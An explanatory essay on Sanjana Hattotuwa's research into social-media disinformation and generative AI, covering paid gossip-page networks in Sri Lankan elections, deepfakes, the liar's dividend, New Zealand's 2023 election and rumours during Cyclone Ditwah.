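# Sanjana Hattotuwa on generative AI, disinformation and democracy

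## Who is Sanjana Hattotuwa, and how does he think disinformation works?

Sanjana Hattotuwa is a Sri Lankan researcher who studies how propaganda and hatred spread on social media, mostly in Sri Lanka and New Zealand. Since 2023 he has also warned that generative AI makes convincing fakes easy to produce and leaves people unsure what is real. He founded Groundviews, Sri Lanka's first citizen journalism website, in 2006 and ran it until June 2020, according to GlobalDev's short profile, *Sanjana Hattotuwa*. His doctoral research examined social media and propaganda in Sri Lanka, and how Twitter users portrayed the Christchurch mosque shootings of March 2019. The University of Otago records that he finished the doctorate in 2021. From July 2021 until October 2024 he was research director of the Disinformation Project, a New Zealand research group. He remains a special adviser to the ICT4Peace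 Foundation, a Swiss organisation that works on technology and peacebuilding.

GlobalDev credits Hattotuwa with more than 180 articles, reports, briefings and other pieces between late 2023 and mid-2025. Much of his evidence comes from quick studies of posts, which he publishes while a campaign or controversy is still running.

Some terms recur in Hattotuwa's work and in the wider debate. Disinformation is false or misleading material that people spread to deceive or harm. Hattotuwa usually uses the broader term information disorders, which also covers honest mistakes and related harms to public information. An influence operation is an organised effort to shape what people think or feel, and its content may be entirely true. In coordinated inauthentic behaviour, people run accounts or pages together but hide who is behind them, so that they look independent.

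Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions. Synthetic media are images, audio or video that people make or alter with such software. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not. Truth decay is the loss of shared confidence in what is factual. The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing real evidence as fake once people know that fakes are common. Provenance is a record of where a piece of media came from and how it changed. Content Credentials (C2PA) is a technical standard for attaching signed provenance information to a media file.

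### From 2019 to 2024

Hattotuwa's model of manipulation does not depend on AI. He set it out in *Elections and info disorders*, Samaraweera's (2026) interview with him for The Daily Morning, a Sri Lankan newspaper. The published excerpts are about Facebook and do not mention generative AI. He bases his argument on a contrast between two Sri Lankan presidential elections.

He said manipulation in 2019 was fairly easy to see. Campaigns used mock polls, misleading material on how to vote, and proxy pages, which promoted a candidate without admitting any tie to the campaign. Researchers could follow these pages and trace the links between them. The EU Election Observation Mission's *Sri Lanka, Presidential Election, 16 November 2019* (2020) reports 105 Facebook pages that leaned towards Sajith Premadasa and 110 that leaned towards Gotabaya Rajapaksa, who won. Sri Lanka had no limits on campaign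 spending at the time.

Hattotuwa was already worried about spending on political advertisements in September 2019, when he wrote to Facebook as a researcher at the Centre for Policy Alternatives, a Colombo think tank. Facebook planned to give Sri Lanka its Ad Library, a public archive of political advertisements. He wanted the fuller report that Indians already had, which showed at a glance how much each party and politician had spent. Facebook had sent no official reply by 7 November, nine days before the vote, when the think tank published its *Letter to Facebook* (2019).

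Hattotuwa says that by 2024 campaigns no longer needed outright falsehoods. They instead targeted mood and perception, using emotional cues, selective amplification and audiences that someone else had already gathered.

Hattotuwa drew a sharper contrast in the interview than in what he wrote at the time. In *The viral spread of propaganda on Facebook* (2024), an article from about two weeks before the vote, he reported the same kind of coordinated behaviour that he had studied in 2019 and 2020, and hidden payments that mirrored those of 2019. The EU observers had also found partisan meme pages in the earlier campaign, when 11 of the 25 most followed political meme pages took a side. Plain lies continued too. UN Sri Lanka (2024) collected examples that included a fabricated report supposedly based on a UN refugee agency survey, and a supposed Indian diplomatic cable that forecast the winner.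 One clear change was that outsiders could see less, because Meta, Facebook's owner, shut down the main tool for watching public pages a few weeks before the 2024 vote.

### How a gossip page joins a campaign

The technique that Hattotuwa describes in most detail starts with a page that has nothing to do with elections. Its administrator posts gossip, jokes or viral clips and attracts followers who get into the habit of reacting and sharing. Protesters set up some of the other pages during the aragalaya, the mass protests of 2022 that drove Rajapaksa from office, and people followed them out of anger at the government.

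As the election approaches, a campaign pays the administrator in cash to post partisan material. The same text then goes up on dozens of pages at about the same time. To someone who follows several of these pages, it looks as if many unconnected people have reached the same opinion.

Facebook's ranking algorithm shows posts to more people when they draw reactions, comments and shares. These followers react readily and pass the posts on in good faith. Hattotuwa calls the relationship parasitic because the organisers choose the content and timing but rely on ordinary users for reach and credibility.

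This spending is hidden. The Ad Library covers advertisements that a campaign pays Meta to run, but here the cash goes to the administrator, who publishes the material as a normal post. Sri Lanka had a law on campaign spending by 2024, but people who ran nominally independent campaigns for a candidate did not have to report what they spent.

Hattotuwa documented part of this chain as it happened. He found one long post supporting Premadasa on 39 Facebook accounts. Another post, on 40 accounts, listed people and the sums they had supposedly gained through corruption, cited no source, and urged a vote for Anura Kumara Dissanayake's party. He found similar copying on behalf of the incumbent, Ranil Wickremesinghe. Forty copies are decent evidence of organisation, though keen supporters copy and paste too, and they are not evidence of who paid. For the payments, he relies on his own dealings with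 the administrators of leading meme and gossip pages, from which he estimates that such promotion cost at least tens of millions of rupees. He is well placed to know, but outsiders cannot check the figure.

In a later study, *How a travel ban on Gotabaya Rajapaksa re-engineered the online defence*, Hattotuwa (2026) tried to tell coordination from ordinary enthusiasm. He examined 7,695 public Facebook posts about Suresh Sallay, a former intelligence chief whom a minister had accused of directing the 2019 Easter Sunday bombings. About 42 per cent of the posts had exactly the same text as others in the set. He attributed some of this to normal news syndication, so he also looked at timing. One call to gather near a Colombo railway station appeared 13 times, from five different owners, within two minutes. One profile published 87 near-identical posts in five minutes. He concluded that some of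 the accounts were highly coordinated, but many others were not.

The same study shows that a large number of reactions does not prove support. Laughing faces made up around 48 per cent of all reactions, and Hattotuwa read much of the laughter as ridicule. His sample included posts that mocked Sallay's defenders, so the laughter does not reliably measure how people received the campaign itself.

### Sinhala posts and the loss of CrowdTangle

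Language helps these networks escape notice. Hattotuwa argues that platforms put few resources, human or automated, into moderating languages with less commercial value, and that most Sinhala content goes unmoderated as a result. The coordinated posts he collected in September 2024 were all in Sinhala, and by his account Facebook's automated systems flagged none of them. Even after fact-checkers rated a claim false, copies of it stayed up with no warning label.

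Researchers lost their best way to see all this when Meta closed CrowdTangle, which had let them and journalists track public posts across many pages. "We begged and pleaded with Meta to keep CrowdTangle," Hattotuwa told Udupa (2024), in *How Sri Lanka’s Laws Are Enabling Hate Speech and Disinformation*. In 2026 he said that the closure had left independent researchers almost entirely blind to the proxy networks. That is slightly overstated in his own case, since he found the 39 and 40 copies and gathered the Sallay posts with the Meta Content Library, the replacement that he considers laughably poor. His narrower complaint from 2024, that nobody outside Meta can now map a whole network of pages and follow it over time, holds up better.

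### Limbic engagement

According to Hattotuwa, posts that contain no lie can still sway voters through what he calls limbic engagement. He means content built to trigger fear, anger or group loyalty before people reason about it. The term refers to the limbic system, a set of brain structures that scientists associate with emotion. People react and share first, and may never ask whether the content is accurate.

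One of the posts he translated in 2024 shows how few claims such content needs to make. In it, a foreign woman says that Sri Lanka was a sinking ship, that the people on board could not see it, and that Wickremesinghe saved them. She adds that Sri Lankans will elect him if they have any gratitude. Mock polls influence feelings differently, by making a candidate look like a winner or a loser. Another post from the same campaign cited a "survey" that gave Wickremesinghe, who finished third in the election, 7.05 million votes, broken down by party and region.

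Hattotuwa thinks these triggers are especially strong in Sri Lanka because they exploit old divisions. The army's defeat of the Tamil Tigers in 2009 ended the civil war but didn't settle the ethnic conflict behind it. He cites the anti-Muslim violence in Kandy in 2018 as a case where online content quickly turned tension into physical attacks. Many citizens also distrust the courts, the press and the Election Commission, so even invented stories seem plausible to them.

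Limbic engagement has a weakness as a theory, because emotion alone cannot distinguish an influence operation from ordinary politics. Honest campaigners also appeal to fear and loyalty, and Hattotuwa himself wrote in 2024 that all election campaigns manipulate their audiences. In the cases he documents, concealment distinguishes the influence operations. Readers do not know that a campaign paid for the post, or that forty pages have a single source.

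### What his figures and studies measured

In the 2026 interview, Hattotuwa said that Dissanayake, the challenger who won, drew five times more Facebook shares than Wickremesinghe and Premadasa combined. He also said that 70 per cent of users who engaged with election content read only the headline before sharing. The published interview gives no method for either figure.

Hattotuwa presents the first figure as evidence of a limit to his own model, since it suggests that real popular momentum can outweigh money. That may have happened, but he had also reported coordinated posting on Dissanayake's side, and the total number of shares doesn't show how many came from voters and how many from hired pages.

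In July 2024, Hattotuwa's *Sri Lanka elections*, one of his two studies of candidates' images that year, compared just over 4,000 tweets by and about the three leading candidates. He found that each man's image varied with the source. Wickremesinghe's official tweets presented him as a calm statesman, while tweets in Sinhala showed him as a cunning survivor or an out-of-touch elitist. His official tweets hardly mentioned corruption, which the public brought up constantly. Hattotuwa concluded that the "real" candidate whom supporters feel they know is a manufactured identity.

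In August he read 4,280 Facebook comments on nine posts, the three most popular from each candidate's official page. He reported in Groundviews (2024) that the commenters formed three largely separate groups. Commenters on Wickremesinghe's and Premadasa's posts barely mentioned the other candidates. Dissanayake's supporters wrote little about policy, and 251 of the 436 emojis under his posts were red hearts.

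Neither study counted shares or tested whether anyone had read past a headline, so neither can support the two figures. A candidate's lead also depends a good deal on which kind of engagement is counted, and the comment totals show the opposite pattern. Wickremesinghe's three posts had drawn more than 14,000 comments and Dissanayake's fewer than 1,400, although Wickremesinghe's were tied to question-and-answer sessions that invited people to write in.

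A bigger gap for the theory is that both studies covered only written text. Hattotuwa worked from machine translations into English and left out memes, photos, audio and video, yet memes and short videos are the first things he names when he explains limbic engagement.

### Why he thinks fact-checking falls short

Hattotuwa calls fact-checking necessary but insufficient, partly because it is too slow. On 5 September 2024, as postal voting began, professional-looking graphics of purported results spread on Facebook, though nobody had counted any postal votes. Election monitors alleged that an official in the president's own media division had shared such results on a personal page, according to the Daily FT's *PMD staffer accused of disseminating false postal vote results* (2024). Fact-checkers issued corrections, but Hattotuwa says the originals had already travelled much further, though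 he gives no figures for either. This was a simple falsehood of the sort fact-checkers are equipped to handle, but their corrections came late and reached too few people.

He also worries about "pink slime" sites, partisan outlets that pass for ordinary news. He says some of them publish disinformation and then fact-check it, so that the correction becomes part of the manipulation. In the milder example he documented from 2024, a Sinhala site ran an unverified story linking Dissanayake's party to a supposed army deserter who was said to be planning attacks on soldiers and police. The site also ran the party's complaint about the story. It may have published both as a deliberate tactic, or it may just print whatever brings in readers.

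His deeper objection would stand even if corrections were instant. A fact-checker needs a claim that could turn out to be false, and the sinking-ship post hardly offers one. Whether Wickremesinghe rescued the country is a political judgement, and a voter who already feels grateful or afraid is unlikely to look for a second opinion. The facts worth checking are who wrote the post, who paid for it, and how many pages published it together, none of which is in the text. That is why his proposals concentrate on exposing networks and money, and why CrowdTangle matters so much to him.

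## How does he say generative AI harms public information and democracy?

The Sri Lankan campaigns that Hattotuwa studied did not need AI, because they had hired pages, copied text and audiences that reacted quickly. In 2023, as image generators and chatbots reached the general public, he began to argue that the new tools would make manipulation easier and also do damage of their own. His main interview from that year is 1News' *Artificial intelligence has potential for harm that 'boggles the mind'* (2023), which appeared in New Zealand on 9 April. He discussed the subject again on television that May, in a December 2024 essay and in comments to Sri Lankan newspapers in 2025.

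### Fakes without skill

Hattotuwa says people no longer need training to make a convincing fake. "Anybody today can create a video, a cartoon, a meme," he said in April, adding that anybody could also clone a face or a voice. In the May interview, which 1News' *Revealed* quoted, he said people "don't need to know Photoshop or video editing" to produce something real enough to sway opinion. He thought ease and speed set the tools apart for bad actors, and he expected fakes on a larger scale than in earlier campaigns. New Zealand was to hold a general election that October.

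The price of making images had fallen too. A subscription to Midjourney, an image generator, cost about NZ$16 a month. Its users type a description, receive four images, and enlarge one or use it as the starting point for more.

The National Party, one of New Zealand's main parties and then in opposition, was already using generative AI. "Yes we have used AI to create some stock images," a spokesperson said in Newshub's *National uses realistic-looking AI-generated health workers, scared woman to front attack ads* (2023). The party's leader, Christopher Luxon, had denied it earlier the same day. The images showed two smiling health workers, masked robbers in a shop, a frightened woman looking out of her home at night, and imitations of the cast of the *Fast and Furious* films. Reporters at 1News then searched Midjourney's public log and found an account that had made two of the party's pictures,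 along with several dozen others that apparently went unused. One prompt read "Scared woman clutching her purse at night." The several dozen attempts cost NZ$16, less than most photographers would charge for that many.

1News included Hattotuwa's May remarks in its report on these advertisements, but none of those it quoted mentions National. He was talking about what the tools allow, and the reporter used the advertisements as an example.

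Luxon defended the advertisements the next day. In RNZ's *Chris Luxon defends National's use of AI* (2023), he argued that a party can either buy a stock photograph of an actor playing a role or generate one, and said, "I don't see the difference in those two things." He also saw no reason to disclose the use of AI, according to 1News' *National's AI-made ads are no big deal* (2023). The comparison is reasonable for the nurses and the robbers, since a stock photograph of a robbery also shows an actor in a crime that never took place. It works less well for the film stars, because an actor who poses for a stock photograph has agreed to do so. The NZ Herald noted that one of the advertisements copied a film actor, though they did not use deepfakes as such.

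Luxon accepted AI-generated still images but not video, where he saw a greater risk of distortion. Paul Duignan, an AI commentator who discussed the technology on the same programme as Hattotuwa, gave him some credit for ruling out video but said, "The problem is stills of what?" Luxon's rule would allow a generated photograph of a rival taking a bribe, even though it would be a deepfake. National did later shift on disclosure. In 1News' *Election 2026* (2026), a spokesperson said that the party sometimes posted AI-generated content and tried to mark it.

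### "Believable enough"

The April 2023 article opens with two fake still images that had spread around the world. One showed the Pope in a $5,000 Balenciaga puffer jacket, and the other showed Donald Trump resisting arrest by half a dozen police officers. The reporter chose both examples, and Hattotuwa's quoted remarks mention neither. According to the reporter, the Trump image succeeded because he was facing criminal charges and it matched what many people already expected to see. It was quickly debunked, but too late for those who could not "un-see" it.

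In Hattotuwa's view, a fake need only be "believable enough to motivate people to do something". A picture meant to start a run on supermarkets, for example, only has to convince people until they reach the shops, even if experts could later show it was fake. This fits what he says about limbic engagement, since frightened or angry people act before they examine anything.

In May 2023, an AI-generated image of an explosion outside the Pentagon quickly spread so widely that the US Department of Defense issued a statement calling it misinformation, as Jean Balchin recounted in the Otago Daily Times' *Election campaign stops in Midjourney*. The denial came fast, but officials still had to spend effort responding to an event that had not happened.

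National's pictures were easier to spot. Balchin listed a baby with six fingers and nurses with skin like plasticine. But she cited research in which volunteers tried to tell real passport-style photographs from faces made by StyleGAN2, an image generator older than Midjourney. "On average, people were pretty much at chance performance," said Sophie Nightingale, a Lancaster University psychologist and co-author of the study.

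That result is several years old and covers only cropped faces. A whole scene gives viewers more to check, such as hands, shadows, street signs and whether any other witness reported the event. But generators have improved a great deal since then, and the extra fingers seen in 2023 images are no longer a dependable clue. Hattotuwa said in November 2025 that the tools now produced highly realistic results quickly (Thotawatte, 2025, *Deepfakes, disinformation, and defiance*).

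Another study in Balchin's column, which bears more directly on Hattotuwa's claim, found that people may be readier to overlook the signs of AI when an image agrees with what they already believe. If so, a clumsy fake of a politician may still convince people who hate him. But Hattotuwa's claim is about action, and neither study tested whether viewers acted on what they saw, such as by changing their vote.

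### Doubt about real evidence

People who cannot tell real faces from fake ones will call a real face fake as often as they do a fake one. Hattotuwa thinks this sort of uncertainty itself helps propagandists. "When nothing is quite certain or true, anything can be projected as authentic," he said in April 2023, calling that "a net benefit for disinformation" and linking it to truth decay.

The liar's dividend is the most concrete form of this benefit. Hattotuwa described the general condition in that interview without using the term, but New Zealand commentators were describing the tactic within weeks. In *Deepfakes, shit-floods and the NZ election*, Manhire (2023) imagined a politician who dismisses an embarrassing recording as a deepfake, and Balchin expected the same.

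A hypothetical election shows how the liar's dividend differs from an ordinary forgery. At nine o'clock on the night before the vote, an anonymous account posts a recording in which a candidate, Anna, seems to promise a donor that she will cut pensions. Someone has forged it from her speeches, and gossip pages share it within minutes. Anna denies it at once, but audio specialists need two days to show that it is fake, and the polls open in ten hours. Some pensioners believe the recording and stay at home, and Anna narrowly loses.

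A month later, a journalist publishes a genuine recording of the winner, Ben, accepting a bribe. Ben says it is a forgery and reminds everyone what happened to Anna. He does not need to make a fake or prove anything. Suppose a voter used to assume that one in a hundred such recordings was forged, but since Anna's defeat she assumes that one in three is. The recording of Ben now persuades her much less than it would have before. If she voted for him, she also has a respectable reason to ignore it.

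Fact-checkers can repair some of the damage to Anna by exposing the forgery that people believed. But exposing it also proves that such forgeries happen, which helps Ben because he gains when people stop believing something true.

The timing in Anna's case is realistic. On the eve of Chicago's mayoral election in February 2023, a Twitter account calling itself Chicago Lakefront News posted audio in which Paul Vallas, a leading candidate, seemed to play down police shootings (Fortune, 2023).

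Hattotuwa took the argument furthest in the December 2024 essay, which he wrote for the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies and which ICT4Peace published. He wrote that generative AI would accelerate epistemic decay, in which competing stories leave people living in incompatible versions of reality. He warned that "if nothing can be believed, everything will be rejected," and that war criminals would benefit because nobody would accept the evidence against them. In *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War*, Alimardani and Rigot describe parties to conflicts using the technology to pass off real atrocities as fabrications and to present faked evidence as real. They argue that the worst consequences have already arrived in Iran.

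The claim in the 2023 interview, that uncertainty lets people pass off anything as true, does not quite match the 2024 essay, which says it leads people to reject everything. The most likely way to reconcile them is that people doubt selectively, accepting what suits their side and calling the rest fake, as Ben's voter does. That would help partisans a good deal, but it is a narrower danger than universal disbelief.

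Hattotuwa's theory is also little help in predicting which countries fakes will harm most, because he treats both low and high trust as weaknesses. In Sri Lanka, he blames distrust of institutions for making invented stories plausible. But in *The shadow play of disinformation*, a set of slides about New Zealand, he called that country extremely vulnerable because its people trust so readily and confuse trust with truth. Both diagnoses may be right, since people can go wrong by trusting too easily or by trusting nothing.

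### Courts, markets and elections

In April 2023, Hattotuwa listed the damage generative AI was likely to do, starting with the courts, which rely on recordings and photographs. He named the judiciary, policing, the admissibility of evidence and the chain of custody, which is the record of who has held a piece of evidence since someone collected it. He then named stock markets, runs on supermarkets and false beliefs about what a politician had said. He also told 1News that the Disinformation Project had written a ten-point analysis of what generative AI might mean for New Zealand, including threats to national security.

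Hattotuwa was forecasting these harms. He said early versions were already visible in disinformation narratives, but the published interview includes no case from a court or a market. The institutions on his list also differ in how much time they have to check what they see. A judge can demand the original file, hear expert witnesses and wait for months, though lawyers who challenge every genuine video can make trials slower and more expensive. A trader who sees a picture of a burning building has perhaps a minute to decide whether to sell, and voters on the eve of an election also have little time.

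By November 2025 he was applying the warning to Sri Lanka's elections. He told Thotawatte that the Election Commission had shown no sign of being prepared for AI-driven disinformation, and that in 2024 it had failed to detect the scale of the threats to the vote and had sometimes made them worse. Samantha Jayasinghe, a deputy commissioner, partly confirmed the weakness, saying that no existing law dealt with AI or deepfakes and that the commission could only refer cases to the police.

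His 2024 essay added humanitarian agencies to the list. Before they can appeal for help, their analysts must work out which reports from a disaster or war are accurate, and Hattotuwa wrote that generative AI would make it "impossible" to do this diligently. That claim is too strong even for his own argument, because later in the essay he wrote that the best solutions would come from careful use of the same technologies.

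### The public as "guinea pigs"

Hattotuwa blames technology companies as well as the people who make fakes. In the April 2023 interview, he accused the companies of releasing tools whose misuse they could not control and whose inner workings they did not fully understand. He said the public had become "the guinea pigs, the lab rats". He compared the releases to handing a medical student a scalpel on the first day and leading them into open-heart surgery. He also complained that leading companies, including Microsoft, were getting rid of the teams that studied the ethics of their products.

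Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, gave some support to this view when he told a US Senate hearing in May 2023 that he was nervous about the effect of generative AI tools on elections and urged regulation. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, was already in wide public use.

Two years later, Hattotuwa also blamed the social media platforms that distribute AI-generated content. He told Thotawatte that they had weakened their enforcement, especially during Trump's second term, and that their algorithms even amplified abusive content. This connects his criticism of AI to his older criticism of Facebook. The ability to produce content cheaply matters much more when algorithms promote that content to a large audience and nobody takes it down.

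He also worries that AI systems can mislead people even when nobody is using them to deceive. Hattotuwa (2025), in *Lived experience over liked algorithms*, a peacebuilding talk he gave in Bangkok, argued that most of the relevant systems come from Western institutions and rest on Western assumptions. He said a system trained on Western peace agreements might overlook traditional ways of reconciling enemies and still present its partial picture very convincingly. Later that year, in the ICIP article *Mediation in the Age of Algorithms*, he urged mediators to treat the apparent authority of AI tools with "profound professional scepticism".

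Hattotuwa does not oppose the technology itself. In the Bangkok talk, he praised a system that can identify likely conflicts up to three years ahead, and he rejected what he called technological pessimism. He objects to who builds the tools, how quickly they release them and who is harmed by mistakes.

### Minorities and women

In *Saviour and scourge*, an August 2025 article in Sri Lanka's Sunday Times, Hassan reports Hattotuwa's view that minority communities face a heightened risk because synthetic media can amplify existing prejudice and abuse. Hassan does not credit him with the stronger claim that minorities suffer most of the harm. Hassan also writes, without attributing the point to Hattotuwa, that believable fakes can exploit ethnic and religious tensions to provoke fear. Hattotuwa has said something similar about the 2018 anti-Muslim violence in Kandy, though the online content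 that did harm there appeared before generative AI was widely available.

Some signs of the same thing appear elsewhere. In February 2026, one New Zealand party told 1News that AI-fabricated content meant to stoke racial tension had targeted its MPs. For *Deepfakes in the Global South*, Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues held three workshops with 49 journalists, lawyers, fact-checkers, campaigners and others from Sri Lanka, India and Bangladesh. They argue that the usual safety rules for online platforms, designed mainly for richer countries, leave people in the region poorly protected from deepfakes. Such workshops can show what harms well-informed people see around them, but not how common those harms are.

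Hattotuwa told Thotawatte that in more than a decade of research he had found that women faced far more dehumanising content than men, and that AI had made it "easier to produce this violative content at scale". Sri Lankan police figures put reports of online sexual harassment of women at 182 in 2021 and 625 in 2024, but it is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI, because the total also includes stalking, blackmail and unsolicited messages. The country's computer emergency team does not track AI-driven attacks separately, and victims often cannot tell whether the offender used AI. The team had documented at least five or six cases of one common type, in which offenders take schoolgirls' profile photographs, generate realistic nude images from them and use these as threats.

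Kanishta Michael, a Sri Lankan politician, told Thotawatte about a 23-year-old member of her team who had just entered politics when her boyfriend, after a quarrel, uploaded an AI-generated sexual picture of her. Family and friends urged her to give up her career, but with Michael's support she persuaded her parents to let her continue. Much of the harm came from fear of what others might believe, which fits Hattotuwa's account. But such a picture can also hurt when nobody believes it. The American politician Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who has survived a sexual assault, said that seeing deepfakes of herself revived the trauma, even though she knew they were fake.

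## Have events since 2023 borne out his warnings?

New Zealand's general election of 14 October 2023 was the first test of Hattotuwa's warnings. He had said in April that anybody could now make a convincing fake. Other commentators went further. In May, The Spinoff warned that anyone could use ChatGPT to "generate an ocean of text", much of it potential fake news.

### New Zealand's 2023 election

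Mona Krewel, who studies social media and politics at Victoria University of Wellington, led a team that analysed more than 4,000 Facebook posts by parties and their leaders from the five weeks before New Zealand's 2023 election. Research assistants fact-checked and classified the posts, according to RNZ's *Fake news didn't play a big role in NZ's 2023 election*. The university published the results in *Five weeks, 4,000 Facebook posts* (2023). False posts made up 0.7 to 3.8 per cent of the total, depending on the week, and most came from a few fringe parties with small followings. Half-truths, which the team defined as mostly correct posts with small inaccuracies, peaked at about 6.5 per cent.

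These figures are evidence against a flood. Campaigners already had AI tools, and National had published AI-generated pictures months earlier, yet the share of false posts started at 2.5 per cent, the same level as in 2020. Although content had become much cheaper to make, Labour, National, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori posted less than they had in 2020. Krewel thinks the most likely reason is that parties went back to knocking on doors after the pandemic. Only ACT, a smaller right-wing party, posted more.

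The study cannot settle Hattotuwa's claim, however, because it covered only pages whose owners post under their own names, and he expects manipulation to come from people who hide their identities. A study of the same design in Sri Lanka would have missed every hired gossip page. Krewel's team also did not measure the use of AI, and a fact-checker could pass National's AI-generated picture of robbers because it makes no factual claim. Krewel warned that disinformation might not stay so low in future campaigns, but also urged people to refrain from "panic mongering".

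### Sri Lanka's 2024 elections

AI fakes circulated before Sri Lanka's presidential election in September 2024, but most seem to have been jokes. A source familiar with the Election Commission's monitoring told Bandara (*AI generated election related videos*) that doctored videos of candidates were common on social media, including some that put a candidate's head on someone else's body to be funny. The commission had found no serious malicious content and no well-organised disinformation campaign against any candidate.

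That is weak reassurance, because the same source said the commission had no tools for debunking AI-generated videos. Hattotuwa also found identical partisan posts on dozens of accounts during the campaign, so the commission probably missed a lot.

His own later account is better evidence that AI mattered little. When Samaraweera asked him in February 2026 about the most common forms of election disinformation, he listed hired page networks, mass text messages, fabricated reports and sites that fact-check their own falsehoods. The published excerpts never mention generative AI. The newspaper may have cut a remark about it, and none of the printed questions is directly about AI. But one question was about how to protect elections from "rapidly evolving digital technologies", and only three months earlier he had criticised the Election Commission as unprepared for AI. If AI fakes had done much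 damage in 2024, he would probably have said so.

A study published the following month sounds more worrying. Democracy Reporting International, an organisation that promotes democracy, concluded that Sri Lanka faces a moderate to high risk from the misuse of generative AI in elections. Daily FT's *New study warns of moderate to high AI-driven risks to electoral integrity* (2026) sets out how the researchers reached this rating. They assessed the country's weaknesses in four areas:

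| Area | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation | High | Fragmented laws, inconsistent oversight of platforms |
| Politics | Moderate but rising | More campaigning on social media, new AI campaign tools |
| Media | Moderate to high | More people online, limited press freedom |
| Society | Moderate to high | Polarisation, low media literacy |

This method measures how exposed Sri Lanka is, not how many fakes have circulated or what effect they had. The researchers acknowledged that documented AI misuse remained limited, with a few early deepfakes and some synthetic campaign material. Most of the weaknesses in the table would also help someone spread disinformation without AI. The study therefore supports Hattotuwa's view that Sri Lanka is vulnerable, but adds little evidence that AI has already harmed its elections.

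Researchers found a similar pattern in Nepal's 2026 election. ButMedia reported that AI-generated content was present but less common than simple edits and recycled pictures with misleading captions.

### The case that supply matters little

Simon, Altay and Mercier predicted in *Misinformation reloaded?* (2023) that generative AI would do less damage than people feared. They argued that demand and attention limit the spread of misinformation much more than supply does. False stories were already free, plentiful and cheap to make, and most went unnoticed. Making more would matter only if many people wanted false stories and could not find enough.

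They cite evidence that the average internet user sees very little misinformation. A small group of very active users consumes most of it, and these people tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions. Everyone else mostly relies on a few familiar news outlets. Someone who looks at a hundred posts a day from such outlets will see roughly the same posts whether there are a million fakes online or a billion.

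The three also doubted that more realistic fakes would change much, because forgers already had Photoshop and AI can help honest journalists too. They calculated that, because people see far more reliable news than misinformation, AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times more than that of reliable news to tip the balance. They also thought the liar's dividend depended little on technology. Donald Trump questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before today's generators existed, and they argued that partisanship and trust in the speaker largely decide whether such denials work.

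Two of them, Simon and Altay, returned to the question after the elections of 2023 and 2024, in which nearly half of the world's population could vote. In *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), they concluded that older influences, including politicians' own willingness to lie, had overshadowed AI. They also stressed that votes are hard to change. An analysis of 40 field experiments estimated that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on whom Americans chose in general elections. In another experiment, an eight-month advertising campaign aimed at two million persuadable voters had only small effects on turnout. An anonymous forger will usually have even less influence if professionals with large budgets have this much difficulty.

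This is a strong argument against the idea that AI fakes routinely decide elections, but it is weaker in the places Hattotuwa knows best. The 2023 article relied mostly on evidence from wealthy democracies and accepted that the effects might be larger elsewhere. It also identified the cost of reaching people, rather than the cost of making content, as the main obstacle to spreading misinformation. In Sri Lanka, campaigns can pay gossip pages to reach people, and the experiments on open campaigning provide little evidence about such hidden persuasion.

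The supply of AI-generated material has also grown since 2024. Before Hungary's 2026 election, the Hungarian fact-checker Zsófia Fülöp said of generative AI, "It is omnipresent in this campaign," according to Global Voices' *Heavy use of AI increases tensions in Hungary’s upcoming election* (2026). She was referring especially to the ruling party, its media and its proxies, who easily found an audience. But she also said that the party's narratives were not new, which fits the sceptics' view that a fake usually supports a story people already know.

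### Cyclone Ditwah

By the sceptics' reasoning, falsehoods can still spread when people badly want information and cannot get it. A natural disaster puts a whole population in that position. Cyclone Ditwah struck Sri Lanka on 28 November 2025 and displaced more than 233,000 people at the height of the emergency. Two days later, posts claimed that the Kotmale dam had burst.

*Public panic, mass displacement and criminal culpability* (Thotawatte, 2025) describes a false rumour that a dam was cracking, which drove hundreds of people from their homes. Several ended up in hospital. Usitha Thisum Ilangakoon, 21, told Thotawatte that his grandfather woke him around midnight, shouting that the dam was cracking. The family stood outside for about 15 minutes while some 40 vehicles sped past, until he rang the police and learned that the story was false. Hundreds of callers also tied up the hotline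 of the Disaster Management Centre, the government agency that coordinates emergencies. One of its officials pointed out that a person in real danger might have been waiting in the queue with a phone about to run out of battery.

Hattotuwa blamed the state more than the platforms. He said its "institutional inability to communicate coherently" had created the space for disinformation. Official messages were mostly in Sinhala, which left Tamil speakers uninformed, and they did not accommodate blind or deaf people. He said officials had repeated the same failures since the 2004 tsunami, which he called "criminal culpability".

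The head of the National Building Research Organisation appeared to support him, saying the organisation had kept its channels up to date and met no false information in its area of work. But the organisation issues landslide warnings, and fact-checkers found landslides were among the most common subjects of false claims. One post said a single landslide had killed 800 families. Clear warnings may well calm people, but they did not stop every rumour.

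The police investigated at least 57 false posts under emergency regulations that the president had promised to use only for dealing with the disaster. According to Prabuddha Athukorala of the fact-checking organisation Fact Crescendo, people had shared most of the claims about broken dams and bridges in panic and often in good faith. Investigating such posts risks punishing frightened people for passing on what they believed was a warning.

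AI played a small part in this. Much of the misleading footage was old video of floods in Indonesia, Nicaragua and India. Hattotuwa said that malicious use of AI had not been the main problem this time, but warned that someone might use it in future to invent a disaster-hit community and collect donations for it.

Yet the cyclone also produced the clearest example of the doubt he had warned about. A photograph from the town of Gampola showed several bodies lying together, and many people who saw it online said that AI had made it, some pointing to details that looked unnatural. Fact Crescendo's *The photos shared showing the Gampola bodies are NOT AI-generated!* explains how its staff established that the picture was real. They ran it through detection tools, then found a second photograph on TikTok with the same people in the background. A man in the picture had earlier posted a video of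 the flooded houses nearby. Two eyewitnesses and the local police chief confirmed that the dead were members of one family who had been trapped in their home by floodwater.

Knowing that such images could be fake was enough to make people question real deaths, without anyone forging anything. No politician stood to gain from this doubt, so it was not a case of the liar's dividend. But people did not reject everything, as Hattotuwa's 2024 essay had predicted they would. Several readers sent the photograph to Fact Crescendo and asked whether it was genuine, which is a sensible response to a shocking picture.

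Warnings like Hattotuwa's may also have contributed to the doubt about the Gampola photograph. Simon, Altay and Mercier warned that excessive alarm about AI can itself reduce trust in accurate news. Some people who doubted the photograph may have seen many AI fakes, while others may only have heard that fakes were everywhere. Athukorala blamed the spread of AI-generated images, but one case is not enough to tell how much of the doubt came from the fakes and how much from the warnings.

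### Harm that does not depend on votes

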